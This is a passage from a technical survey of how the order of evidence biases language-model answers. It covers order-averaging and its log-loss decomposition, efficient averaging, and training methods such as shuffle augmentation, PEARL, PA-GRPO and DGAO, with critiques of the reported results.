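Making the answer consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. On a question with two options, voting over all orders makes the model always right if it was right in 60% of them, and always wrong if it was right in 40%. Accuracy rises only if the gains on the first kind of question exceed the losses on the second. For the three models Cheng and colleagues tested, voting changed mean accuracy by less than one point.

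Guda and colleagues report much larger changes for three small models. Each cell shows accuracy in the original order, then accuracy after averaging.

| Model | TeleQnA | MedMCQA | ARC-Challenge | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.6 → 57.1 | 47.9 → 48.7 | 80.4 → 83.9 | 73.7 → 94.7 |
| Phi-2 | 25.7 → 32.8 | 35.9 → 36.9 | 55.2 → 45.5 | 63.0 → 93.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.4 → 51.6 | 37.0 → 38.4 | 51.8 → 53.7 | 48.9 → 83.7 |

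QASC has eight options per question, which may make averaging more effective. If a model's wrong answers are spread over seven options, the right one can be the most common answer even if the model picks it in well under half of the orders. But gains of 21 to 35 points are far larger than those in the other results and need replication. Phi-2 lost almost 10 points on ARC-Challenge. An unusually lucky original order probably doesn't explain this loss, because the standard deviation of Phi-2's accuracy across orders was only 1.1 points.

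### The order-averaging decomposition

Chlon and colleagues derive exactly how much averaging saves in log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the true outcome. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Let $b(y)$ be the correct probability of outcome $y$, $q_g(y)$ the model's probability when it reads the evidence in order $g$, and $\bar q(y)$ the mean of $q_g(y)$ over orders. The expected extra loss from using $q$ when $b$ is correct is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

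$$D(b\,\|\,q)=\sum_y b(y)\log\frac{b(y)}{q(y)}.$$

To compare a single order with the average, split the logarithm into two parts:

$$\log\frac{b(y)}{q_g(y)}=\log\frac{b(y)}{\bar q(y)}+\log\frac{\bar q(y)}{q_g(y)}.$$

Weighting by $b(y)$, summing over outcomes and averaging over orders gives

$$\mathbb{E}_g\,D(b\,\|\,q_g)=D(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J=\sum_y b(y)\Big[\log\bar q(y)-\mathbb{E}_g\log q_g(y)\Big].$$

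The left side is the expected extra loss from one random order. The first term on the right is the extra loss of the order-averaged predictor, and $J$ is the order-averaging gain. The logarithm of a mean is never less than the mean of the logarithms, so $J$ can't be negative. $J$ is zero only if the probability of each possible outcome is the same in every order. The derivation requires $b$ to be the same in every order, so it applies only to exchangeable evidence.

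With an even prior, the correct probability in the well example is 0.857, and the faulty updater's losses are as follows.

| Prediction | Probability of contamination | Divergence from Bayes' rule (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio 4 first | 0.923 | 0.0249 |
| Ratio 0.5 first | 0.809 | 0.0080 |
| Ratio 3 first | 0.912 | 0.0162 |
| One random order, expected | – | 0.0164 |
| Order-averaged | 0.882 | 0.0027 |

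The gain is 0.0137 nats, or 84% of the expected loss. The remaining 0.0027 nats is error that the orders share. In every order the updater gives too much weight to some sample, and averaging spreads that excess over all three, which turns the primacy effect into general overconfidence. The overconfidence is easiest to see if we average the log odds instead of the probabilities. Each sample then counts 7/6 as much as it should, and the odds come out at about 8.1 to 1 instead of 6 to 1.

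Averaging over input orders completely removes the bias in the two-layer toy model, which averaged decibans under a causal mask. The model's three weights always sum to one, so the extra weight on the first sample reduces the total weight on the other two. Across the orders, each sample's weight averages one third, so the averaged output is 2.6, the plain average of the three values.

The decomposition compares the average with a typical order, so the best order can still beat the average. In the well example the average beats all three cases, but if one order gave exactly the right probability and the others did not, that order would beat the average. Chlon and colleagues also show that the mean squared total variation distance between two random orders is at most twice the expected divergence of one order. If a model comes close to Bayes' rule in a typical order, its answers therefore can't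 differ much between orders.

### Measured gains

Chlon and colleagues measured the gain on MMLU by reordering the worked examples in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,200 questions, each with eight examples in 16 random orders.

| Measure | Mean of single orders | Order-averaged | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.7235 | 0.7212 | −0.0023 (−0.0026 to −0.0020) |
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 70.1% | +0.2 points (−0.2 to +0.7) |

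Averaging reliably lowered the log loss, but only by 0.3%, and accuracy did not change significantly. Most of the model's errors on this test have little to do with order, since the model was wrong in all 16 orders on 319 of the 359 questions that the order-averaged predictor got wrong. Even picking the best order for each question could correct only the other 40, or 3.3% of the test.

The gain was larger on multiple-choice questions adapted from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Log loss was 1.542 with one order, 1.516 with two, 1.502 with four and 1.495 with eight, while accuracy stayed near 43%. When predictions differ only slightly between orders, the extra loss is roughly proportional to their variance, and averaging $k$ independent orders divides that variance by $k$. So $k$ orders should capture about $1-1/k$ of the full gain. If the full gain is 0.054 nats, the loss should fall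 by 0.027 with two orders, 0.041 with four and 0.047 with eight. The measured reductions were 0.026, 0.041 and 0.048. Going from eight orders to 16 would reduce the loss by only about 0.003 more.

The third test used 3,059 factual questions, each with 3 to 60 retrieved passages in orders that roughly preserved the search ranking. The gain from averaging over orders was 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.0098 for Llama-3.1-8B, which means averaging raised the probability of the scored answer by about 11% for Qwen and 1% for Llama, compared with its geometric mean over single orders. The spread between orders grew with the number of passages.

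These two gains measure how much the orders disagree, not whether averaging brought the models closer to the truth. *Predictable Compression Failures*, which reports the same figures but names the first model as Qwen-2-7B, scores the answer the model gave in the first order instead of the correct answer. The gain can't be negative for any answer, right or wrong, so only its size is informative. Averaging can lower log loss even where order carries meaning. On one such navigation task, Chlon and colleagues found that Qwen's log loss fell from 1.86 to 1.47 with 16 orders, while its accuracy went from 65.0% to 64.4%.

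### Why one random shuffle is not enough

A program could also shuffle the evidence once and use the model's answer. This needs no extra model calls, but its expected loss is that of one random order, the left side of the decomposition, so it gets none of the gain from averaging over orders. Each answer still depends on order as much as before. The faulty updater's answer, for example, would still depend on which sample came first. Over many questions, though, shuffling stops the favoured position from always going to the same kind of item, such as the top search result.

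Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested this on summaries of conflicting evidence. All the pieces of evidence were valid, so a balanced summary should draw on them about equally. They measured each piece's contribution with Shapley values, which average how much the piece raises the likelihood of the summary when added to each possible subset of the others. The table shows the share contributed by the piece placed first. The even share is one divided by the average number of pieces.

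| Type of conflict | Even share | Llama-3.1-8B, original order | Llama-3.1-8B, shuffled | GPT-OSS-20B, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people with the same name | 34% | 69.0% | 59.0% | 55.2% |
| Different levels of detail | 19% | 38.4% | 35.3% | 27.4% |
| Opposing viewpoints | 22% | 35.0% | 47.4% | 46.5% |

After shuffling, the first piece still contributed more than an even share in every case, and far more in all but one. For Llama, the first piece's share fell in two types of conflict and rose in the third. Shuffling changes which piece comes first, but the model still relies most on whichever piece is first.

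Sorting the evidence by its content, for example alphabetically, would give the same answer for every input order and need only one run of the model. The flip rate would be zero, but the model would still favour one position, and the piece sorted into that position would always benefit. A low flip rate therefore does not show that a model weighs its evidence evenly.

### The cost of using more orders

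Averaging over every order of $n$ items takes $n!$ runs, which is 40,320 for eight items and about 3.6 million for ten. Programs therefore usually average over a sample of orders. The runs can happen in parallel, so they mainly add computation rather than waiting time. Tang and colleagues found that five shuffles gave 67% of the improvement that 20 shuffles gave.

An average over a sample of orders still depends somewhat on which orders are in the sample. *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026) measured how often a model picking the best of eight candidate database queries made the same choice when the starting order changed. Random choice would agree 12.6% of the time. The model made the same choice 19.0% of the time without averaging and about 23% with a few shuffles of the whole list. Group-based shuffling raised this to 29.0%, and a tie-breaking rule raised it to 33.2%. The agreed choice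 was correct only 22.6% of the time.

Averaging over cyclic shifts instead of all permutations takes only $n$ runs. For items A, B and C, the shifts are ABC, BCA and CAB, so each item takes each position once. For the faulty updater, this gives the same mean as all six orders, 0.882, because the updater's error depends only on which sample comes first. But A comes before B in two of the three shifts, so under a causal mask B can attend to A in two runs and A can attend to B in only one. Cyclic shifts can therefore leave some order bias. *Hearing the Order* (2025) tested models that answer questions about audio and found that cyclic shifts improved on the original order and that using all permutations improved results further.

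Even $n$ runs can be too many for a long list. *Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026) tested cyclic averaging on LLaVA-OneVision, which had to find the right image among several. With four images, averaging worked very well, but a single-run correction calibrated on five examples came within 0.4 points of it. On deliberately difficult image sets, the gap was 3.3 points. For ranking search results with Qwen3-0.6B, *Learning from Emptiness* (2026) found that one additional run on a content-free input was enough to estimate and correct the model's position bias. This did at least as well as permutation self-consistency with 10 shuffles.

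Guda and colleagues reduce the computation needed for each order rather than the number of orders. Their method, BaQCKV (batch question-context KV caching), applies to multiple-choice questions where the question and any context come before the options. The model processes this shared text once and stores its keys and values. It then processes all the reordered option lists in one batch, with each list attending to the stored text. The causal mask keeps the shared text from attending to the options, so the stored keys and values are correct for every order. The method would not work with Set-LLM, where the question attends to the options.

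If the shared text has $S$ tokens and the options have $O$, then $k$ separate runs process $k(S+O)$ tokens, and BaQCKV processes $S+kO$. The share it saves is

$$\frac{(k-1)\,S}{k\,(S+O)}.$$

With 60 tokens of shared text, 40 tokens of options and 24 orders, the total falls from 2,400 tokens to 1,020, a saving of 57.5%. That is still about ten times as many as a single run. Guda and colleagues measured token savings of 36% to 55% and time savings of 84% to 95%. They also claim token savings of over 90% in their text, which contradicts their table.

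BaQCKV saves much less computation when the evidence changes order. Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens of instructions followed by 2,000 tokens of documents. Only the instructions are the same in all 24 orders, so the saving is about 2%. Guda and colleagues also report zero order bias on every dataset, but the method guarantees this only when it averages over all orders. For the eight options in QASC, they used at most 24 of the 40,320 possible orders, so a different sample of orders could give a different answer.

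### Why averaging changes only the output

Averaging over all orders makes the final probabilities and the answer invariant. Each run still uses the model's usual mask and position encoding, so the hidden states within it depend on order as much as before. A probe that could read the faulty updater's belief would measure 0.923 in one run and 0.809 in another, and no run would contain the combined belief, 0.882. PINE and Set-LLM instead make the hidden states themselves equivariant or invariant.

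All the runs together could be seen as a single larger network. *Predictable Compression Failures* describes such a network, in which identical copies of a model each read the input in one order and a final layer averages their probabilities. The network is invariant to order only from that final layer onwards. No copy has access to what the others computed, so the network can't use one order to correct a misreading in another. The paper presents the network as a theoretical device and does not claim that an ordinary model contains anything like it.

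This matters whenever a system uses more than the final probabilities. A program can average the probability of "contaminated" over 20 orders of the evidence, but not the 20 written explanations. Any explanation it shows the user comes from a single order and may support a different conclusion from the combined answer. If the model then continues the conversation from that text, that order can affect everything it writes next.

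Yang and colleagues also found the preference for early evidence in the model's hidden states. They compared the final token's hidden state when the model was given all the evidence with the mean of its hidden states when the model was given each piece alone. In both Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the combined state leaned towards the first piece throughout the layers. They then added a fixed vector to the hidden states to move them towards the mean. On questions with conflicting dates, this raised Llama's accuracy from 19.5% to 38.7%. However, a different vector that made the model rely more on its context raised accuracy to 34.7%, so most of the improvement may not come from correcting order bias.

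Because averaging leaves the individual runs unchanged, a program can also use differences between their results as a warning. *Predictable Compression Failures* takes the lowest probability across several orders and calculates how much information is needed to raise it to a target reliability. If the evidence appears to provide less than that, the system declines to answer. In a test on 528 questions with six orders each, the 95% interval for the rate of unsupported answers was 0.0% to 0.7%, and the system declined to answer between 20.6% and 27.9% of the questions.

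## Does training on permuted evidence remove order bias?

PINE and Set-LLM guarantee invariance by changing how attention works. Training on permuted evidence keeps the causal mask and position encoding, and is meant to teach the model to ignore order. The trained model needs only one run per question, so it uses less compute than averaging, but it is not guaranteed to treat a new list the same way in every order. How close it comes to invariance depends partly on the training objective.

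### Four training signals

Let $q_g(y)$ be the probability the model assigns to answer $y$ when the evidence is in order $g$, and let $y^*$ be the correct answer.

| Training signal | Objective |
|---|---|
| Shuffle augmentation | Minimise $\mathbb{E}_g[-\log q_g(y^*)]$ |
| Worst-order training | Minimise $\max_g[-\log q_g(y^*)]$ |
| Consistency loss | Minimise $\mathbb{E}_g[-\log q_g(y^*)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{g,h}[d(q_g,q_h)]$ |
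| Reinforcement learning with an agreement reward | Maximise $\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_g}[R(y)+\lambda\,C(y)]$ |

Shuffle augmentation trains the model on reordered copies of each example, keeping the target answer the same. Worst-order training uses only the order in which the model does worst. A consistency loss adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the distance $d$ between the model's answer distributions in two orders $g$ and $h$. In reinforcement learning, the model samples an answer and earns a reward $R$ if the answer is correct. An agreement reward $C$ depends on whether the answer matches those the model samples in other orders.

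Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question in two orders. The table shows how three possible results score.

| Probability of the right answer | Mean log loss | Worst log loss | Squared difference | Expected accuracy | Chance that sampled answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0 | 70% | 58% |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.693 | 0.16 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 1.609 | 1.609 | 0 | 20% | 68% |

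A reward for correctness alone gives the first two models the same score. The consistent one has a slightly lower mean log loss and a much lower worst-order loss. The third model has the highest agreement but is usually wrong, so a consistency loss or agreement reward must be combined with an accuracy term.

### Does shuffle augmentation penalise disagreement?

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order Fairness*, argue that shuffle augmentation treats each order as an independent sample and doesn't explicitly penalise differences between orders. The loss indeed has no separate term for disagreement, but it does penalise disagreement indirectly. The order-averaging decomposition, applied to a question with one correct answer, gives

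$$\mathbb{E}_g[-\log q_g(y^*)]=-\log\bar q(y^*)+J,\qquad J\ge 0.$$

The average log loss over orders exceeds the log loss of the averaged answer by $J$, so a model can lower its loss by giving the averaged answer for every order. In the example, $J$ is 0.399 − 0.357 = 0.042.

This pressure has two weaknesses. First, it depends only on the probability of the correct answer. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 in both orders but puts the other 0.4 on a different wrong answer each time, $J$ is zero. Second, it fades as the model learns its training examples. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.99 in one order and 0.95 in the other, $J$ is only about 0.0002. Once a model has memorised the training answers, the pressure therefore does almost nothing to make it more consistent, although its answers to new questions may still change with the order of the evidence.

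Chu and colleagues also suggest that augmented training leads models to give consistently wrong answers for the sake of consistency. The loss does not reward this, since a consistently wrong model has the highest loss in the table. If augmentation does make models worse, something else must be the cause.

### Shuffle augmentation in practice

Augmentation reduced accuracy in experiments by Chu and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B separately on five datasets, with 2,000 training questions per dataset. SQuAD and SearchQA questions came with five documents, one of them relevant. Questions from the other three datasets came with worked examples, 16 for classifying film reviews (SST2) and four for maths problems (GSM8K and CM17K). For augmentation, they used eight random orders of each question's documents or examples. DGAO is their own reinforcement learning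 method.

Each cell shows mean accuracy, then consistency, averaged over the three models. Consistency is the share of the eight orders for which a model gives its most common answer.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Shuffle augmentation | DGAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 91.0 / 98.5 | 89.6 / 99.3 | 91.4 / 99.2 |
| SQuAD | 77.6 / 89.1 | 67.9 / 86.9 | 79.0 / 89.5 |
| SearchQA | 62.3 / 81.6 | 61.5 / 87.1 | 65.8 / 84.4 |
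| GSM8K | 26.9 / 56.2 | 20.1 / 58.1 | 27.2 / 57.0 |
| CM17K | 18.3 / 69.3 | 12.8 / 76.8 | 18.8 / 69.1 |
| Mean | 55.2 / 78.9 | 50.4 / 81.6 | 56.4 / 79.8 |

Augmentation raised consistency by 2.7 points on average and lowered accuracy by 4.8. But the augmented models trained for much longer. Both versions ran for three epochs with eight examples per update, so ordinary fine-tuning took 750 updates and augmentation took 6,000. The augmented models trained on each question 24 times instead of three. Chu and colleagues mention overfitting as a possible cause of the lower accuracy. It could explain the drop even if consistency and correctness don't conflict. A comparison with equal numbers of updates would help settle this.

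In *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, He, He and colleagues (2025) found that augmentation had the opposite effect on accuracy in logic problems. Each problem lists premises and asks whether a conclusion follows. The researchers added one copy of each problem with its premises shuffled, and mixed in an equal amount of general conversation data. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over three datasets.

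| Model | Original order, without → with shuffled copies | Shuffled order, without → with shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.9 → 70.7 | 61.8 → 69.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.9 → 63.1 | 52.9 → 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.2 → 58.7 | 44.5 → 58.4 |

Extra training on the same problems doesn't seem to explain the gains, because models trained on shuffled copies were also ahead after the same number of training steps. However, the training mostly improved reasoning regardless of order. The gap between original and shuffled orders narrowed for Llama-2-13B, from 2.0 points to 0.5, but widened for Llama-3-8B, from 1.1 to 1.7. He and colleagues compare only overall accuracy, so their results don't show how often reordering changes individual answers.

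More copies helped only up to a point. On one dataset, accuracy on shuffled problems rose from 76.7% with one copy to 83.6% with four, then fell to 79.9% with five. This fits the idea that Chu and colleagues' eight copies, with no general data mixed in, were too many for their small training sets.

He and colleagues also reordered the steps of written solutions, where a step that uses an earlier result must come after it. They extracted these dependencies and generated only valid orders, which raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points. When they ignored the dependencies, Llama-3-8B scored 7.6 points lower on shuffled problems from FOLIO, the dataset with the tightest dependencies.

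### A debiased reranker

Shuffling seems to work best in search ranking, where training data often has a strong position bias. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rank 20 passages. Relevant passages tended to come early in the original training lists because a search engine had already sorted them. A model can do well on such data by relying on the existing order.

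Their method, DebiasFirst, makes two changes. The first, balanced shuffling, shuffles a list once, divides it into groups and rotates the groups, so that each passage appears equally often in different parts of the list. The second reweights the loss. Qiao and colleagues measured how often an existing ranker moves a passage from each input position to each output position, then gave common moves less weight and rare moves more. The table shows nDCG for the top ten results, averaged over ten datasets.

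| Training | Passages in search order | Passages shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| No shuffling | 50.2 | 40.3 |
| Random shuffling | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| Balanced shuffling | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| DebiasFirst | 52.4 | 52.0 |

Random shuffling closed most of the gap between the two test conditions, and balanced shuffling closed it completely. Random shuffling can, by chance, leave relevant passages slightly more common in some positions. Some order dependence survived training even where the averages were equal, since quality still improved a little when Qiao and colleagues combined DebiasFirst's rankings from several shuffles, a method called permutation self-consistency. Without combining, DebiasFirst beat the combined rankings of the model it builds on in all 20 shuffles on one test set and in 17 of 20 on another.

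DebiasFirst did slightly worse than earlier rankers when the relevant passage was among the first three. Those rankers favour early passages, which helps them in that case but hurts them when the relevant passage comes later.

### Training against the worst order

Random shuffles spend much of the training on orders that the model already handles well. PEARL instead trains a second network to find difficult ones. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, apply it to prompts that contain several worked examples, and it finds a difficult order in four steps:

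1. An encoder reads the examples and the question and produces a vector for each example.
2. The network combines these vectors into a matrix of scores, which estimate how much harder the task would be if two examples swapped places.
3. The network adds random noise to the scores and rescales the rows and columns until each sums to one. At a low temperature, the result is close to a permutation, but gradients can still pass through it.
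4. The language model answers with the examples in that order. The network updates its weights to raise the model's loss, and the model updates its own to lower it.

After training, only the language model is kept. The method approximates the worst-order objective, because the network generates one difficult order instead of checking them all. Chen and colleagues' formal definition applies the same permutation to every prompt in the dataset, which would change nothing if the examples were already in random order. The method is useful because the network selects an order for each prompt.

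Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 1,950 prompts from 13 tasks and tested it on four others, of which two are classification tasks and two require written answers. The table shows average performance over all orders, then performance in the worst order for each prompt.

| Worked examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | Shuffle augmentation | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.3 / 49.4 | 57.5 / 48.6 | 62.9 / 56.4 |
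| 3 | 57.8 / 38.3 | 56.1 / 39.7 | 63.1 / 46.9 |
| 4 | 59.7 / 30.6 | 57.7 / 31.8 | 63.1 / 39.6 |

PEARL raised the worst-order score by 7 to 9 points on tasks the model had not trained on. Average performance also rose by 3.4 to 5.6 points, so part of the gain is general improvement. With four examples, the gap between the average and the worst order shrank only from 29.1 points to 23.5. Worst-order scores fall within each column as the number of examples grows, but this could happen without any increase in bias, because four examples have 24 possible orders and two examples have only two.

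Shuffle augmentation barely helped in this test. Training lasted only two epochs, with a new shuffle at each step, so if the baseline followed the same schedule, it was trained on each prompt in at most two orders. Chu and colleagues, by contrast, made 24 passes over each question.

PEARL's benefit carried over to longer lists. Chen and colleagues trained the model on prompts with five examples and tested it with up to 64.

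| Worked examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | PEARL |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.8 / 21.3 | 66.5 / 29.7 |
| 16 | 66.9 / 21.3 | 70.5 / 26.3 |
| 32 | 67.4 / 19.3 | 70.0 / 26.4 |
| 64 | 68.1 / 20.6 | 70.4 / 28.2 |

The reported worst-order gains of 24% to 40% are relative percentages, and the absolute gains are 5.0 to 8.4 points. No search can cover every order of 64 examples, so the true worst scores may be lower. Results on other models were similar. With three examples, the worst-order score rose by 6.7 points for Mistral-7B, 6.8 for Gemma-7B, 6.4 for Llama-2-7B and 4.1 for Llama-2-13B.

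### Penalising disagreement directly

A consistency loss compares the model's whole answer distributions across evidence orders, so it also penalizes disagreement about which wrong answer is likely. It doesn't use the correct answer, and the penalty remains when the model learns the training answers in one order but not in another. However, a model can avoid the penalty by giving every question the same vague answer.

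In the Zuse paper, which a company published, adding reordered copies left the flip rate almost unchanged, at 13.1% compared with 13.6%. A consistency loss reduced the flip rate by about a third, from 10.5% to 6.8%, but lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points.

This is the pattern one would expect if the indirect pressure from augmentation were weak, but the evidence is limited. Each result comes from a single random seed, so it is hard to tell how much of a half-point change is chance, and the paper doesn't disclose its data, so others can't easily check the results. The step that added reordered copies also added other training, which could have hidden a benefit from the copies or produced the small improvement. The two comparisons also start from different flip rates, so they don't test the two signals on the same model.

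### Rewarding agreement with PA-GRPO

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, add an agreement reward to GRPO. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. PA-GRPO puts answers from different orders of the same question into one group. For answer $i$ in order $t$, the reward and the resulting advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the update, are

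$$r_{ti}=R_{ti}+\lambda C_{ti},\qquad A_{ti}=\frac{r_{ti}-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over all orders and samples. There are also small rewards for length and format.

The method reorders answer options or two responses under comparison, not evidence. For four options, it uses the four cyclic shifts and the reverse order, and an answer earns the agreement reward if it matches the most common answer in the group. For two responses, it uses both orders and compares the sampled answers in pairs. With the default weight $\lambda=1$, an answer in such a pair earns:

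| Answer | Other order's answer is right | Other order's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong | −2 | 0 |

When the model's answer under the other order is wrong, a right answer earns no more reward than a wrong one. Doubling the weight on agreement would give the wrong answer a reward of 1 and the right answer −1, so the reward would favour being consistently wrong. When Zheng and colleagues doubled this weight for Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.5 points on all seven benchmarks, and consistency rose on only three.

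They trained on human comparisons of chatbot responses and on exam questions, then tested on four benchmarks of response pairs and three of multiple-choice questions. Each cell gives average accuracy, then average consistency. For response pairs, consistency is the share of pairs for which the model makes the same choice in both orders. For multiple-choice questions, it is the share of all 24 orders that give the most common answer.

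| Model | Before training | GRPO | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 / 43.6 | 66.1 / 74.9 | 68.7 / 78.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7 / 66.9 | 70.0 / 79.0 | 74.7 / 84.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.7 / 79.7 | 79.1 / 87.2 | 79.8 / 88.0 |

Ordinary GRPO accounts for between two thirds and nine tenths of the gain in consistency. For Llama, some of that gain may come from learning to answer in the right format. Before training, the model was right on only 35.0% of the pairs in JudgeBench, where guessing would give 50%, so many of its answers were probably unusable. The reported GRPO accuracy for Qwen3-8B is slightly too low, because it includes a score of 56.6% on one test where the consistency and majority-vote results imply at least 59.7%.

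The agreement reward and the shared baseline across orders each improve consistency slightly. For Llama, the reward alone raised average consistency by 1.1 points over GRPO, the shared baseline alone by 1.3, and both together by 3.4. Order bias remains even in the largest model. After PA-GRPO, Qwen3-32B still changed its choice on 24.8% of JudgeBench pairs when the responses were swapped.

Another test suggests that the model did not learn to ignore order in general. In training, an option's letter changed when the option moved. Zheng and colleagues then tested the model on options that moved but kept their letters. On PreferenceBench, another set of response pairs, Llama's consistency was 66.9% in this test, compared with 87.2% in the training format.

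### What DGAO rewards

DGAO (dual group advantage optimisation) is Chu and colleagues' attempt to reward accuracy and stability together. The model answers each question once in each of eight orders, and an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Let $R_{ji}$ be the score for question $j$ in order $i$, $\bar R_j$ the question's mean score over its orders, and $b$ the mean over the batch. The advantage, before Chu and colleagues rescale it over the batch, is

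$$A_{ji}=\alpha(\bar R_j-b)+(1-\alpha)(R_{ji}-\bar R_j).$$

They intend the first term to reward stable questions and the second to reward correct answers. But with their default of $\alpha=0.5$, the question's mean cancels out:

$$A_{ji}=\tfrac12(R_{ji}-b).$$

A correct answer then gets the same credit whether the model was right in all the other orders or in none. The default version of DGAO therefore has no explicit reward for agreement, and Chu and colleagues criticise shuffle augmentation for the same omission. It rewards correctness in each order separately, so consistency can improve only as a by-product.

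Other values of $\alpha$ don't really change the goal. They make an answer's advantage depend on the scores of answers given in other orders, but the model samples those answers independently, so on average their scores don't favour one answer over another. With $\alpha=1$, an answer's own correctness makes up only an eighth of its question's mean, and the rest is mostly noise. This may be why Llama's accuracy on SearchQA fell from 62.5% to 57.8% at that setting.

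In the earlier table, DGAO raised average accuracy by 1.2 points and consistency by 0.9 over ordinary fine-tuning. It improved accuracy in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, while shuffle augmentation did so in only one. But augmentation had higher consistency than DGAO in nine of the 15. DGAO also uses augmentation, since Chu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on half of the augmented data and used the other half for reinforcement learning.

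The gains persisted on longer lists but stayed small. After training on five SQuAD documents, Llama had the following accuracy and consistency on these lists.

| Documents | Ordinary fine-tuning | Shuffle augmentation | DGAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 60.6 / 77.2 | 37.5 / 61.9 | 63.9 / 78.6 |
| 64 | 49.3 / 67.5 | 25.0 / 50.1 | 52.8 / 68.3 |

Augmentation did much worse here than on short lists, which again suggests overfitting. Chu and colleagues find that DGAO improves the ratio of consistency to accuracy on other tasks, but this ratio is a poor measure of transfer because it also rises when accuracy falls.

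Their comparison with PINE is also hard to interpret. They report 81.8% consistency for PINE on SQuAD, although PINE should give the same answer for every order apart from the effects of labels, ties and rounding. The prompts may have contained numbered labels, or the implementation may have been faulty.

### Training from the start on exchangeable data

A June 2026 study of multi-task Bayesian in-context training got a much better result than these partial improvements. Its model has an ordinary causal mask but was trained from the start on exchangeable data, and its predictions barely vary with order. A model with a causal mask can therefore learn to give nearly order-invariant predictions.

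Another experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that training from scratch is not enough by itself to remove order bias. They trained a small transformer to predict the output of a random linear function from a few examples, whose order carries no information. After ordinary training, the squared error with five examples was 1.28 on average and 5.03 in the worst order. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.0, so the model had not learned the task well. The training set had only 40,000 functions, and the model saw each about 1,600 times on average, so it may have memorised them instead of learning to infer new ones. PEARL reduced the error to 0.87 on average and 1.33 in the worst order.

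The June 2026 model probably succeeded in part because, unlike a pretrained language model, it had no order biases from ordinary text to unlearn. Fine-tuning also involves far fewer updates. PEARL's language-model experiment took 246, while the linear-function experiment took 500,000.

The range of the training data probably matters too. If every training sequence is exchangeable, ignoring order is always correct. A language model, however, must ignore order where it is irrelevant and remain sensitive to it everywhere else. PA-GRPO's results with fixed letters suggest that a model can learn to ignore order in one format without doing so in another.

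The indirect penalty in log loss may also last longer when a model predicts uncertain outcomes from fresh data. Such a model can't drive its loss to zero by memorising answers, so any variation between orders keeps adding to its loss. Fine-tuning on a few thousand questions with fixed answers can remove the penalty on the training set while the model still changes its answers to new questions when the evidence is reordered. This would explain why reordered copies did so little in the Zuse paper and in Chen and colleagues' tests, but no experiment has isolated this effect. One could fine-tune a pretrained model on a continuous supply of new exchangeable problems and compare it with a model that sees the same number of reordered copies from a fixed set.

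## Does multi-turn fine-tuning help when evidence arrives in pieces?

The methods so far assume that all the evidence is in one prompt. In a conversation, a user may give one fact, read the reply and then add another, so order can also affect the answer through the model's earlier replies. If the unfavourable well sample comes first, the model may reply that the well is probably clean, and that reply is in its context when it reads the other two samples. A different order would have led to a different reply, so attention that ignores the order of the samples wouldn't remove this effect.

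Several 2026 methods fine-tune models for conversations in which information arrives gradually. They aim to recover the accuracy that models lose in these conversations, which is a different goal from making the order of the information irrelevant.

### Reordering, splitting and replying

A conversation can differ from a single prompt in the order of the information, its division into separate pieces, and the model's replies between those pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) compared several versions of the same task to find out which of these changes lowers performance. They split each task into short pieces called shards. For example, one maths problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first shard asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and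 each later shard adds one fact.

| Version | Order of the pieces | Split into pieces | Model replies between pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Original | No | No |
| Concatenated | Question first, then by importance | Yes, as bullet points in one prompt | No |
| Shuffled concatenation | Question first, then random | Yes, as bullet points in one prompt | No |
| Sharded conversation | Question first, then chosen by a simulated user | Yes, at most one per turn | Yes |

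They ran the full, concatenated and sharded versions of 600 tasks on 15 models, ten times each. On average, models kept 95.1% of their full-version score on the concatenated version and 61% on the sharded one. The table shows the scores of GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested.

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
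| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

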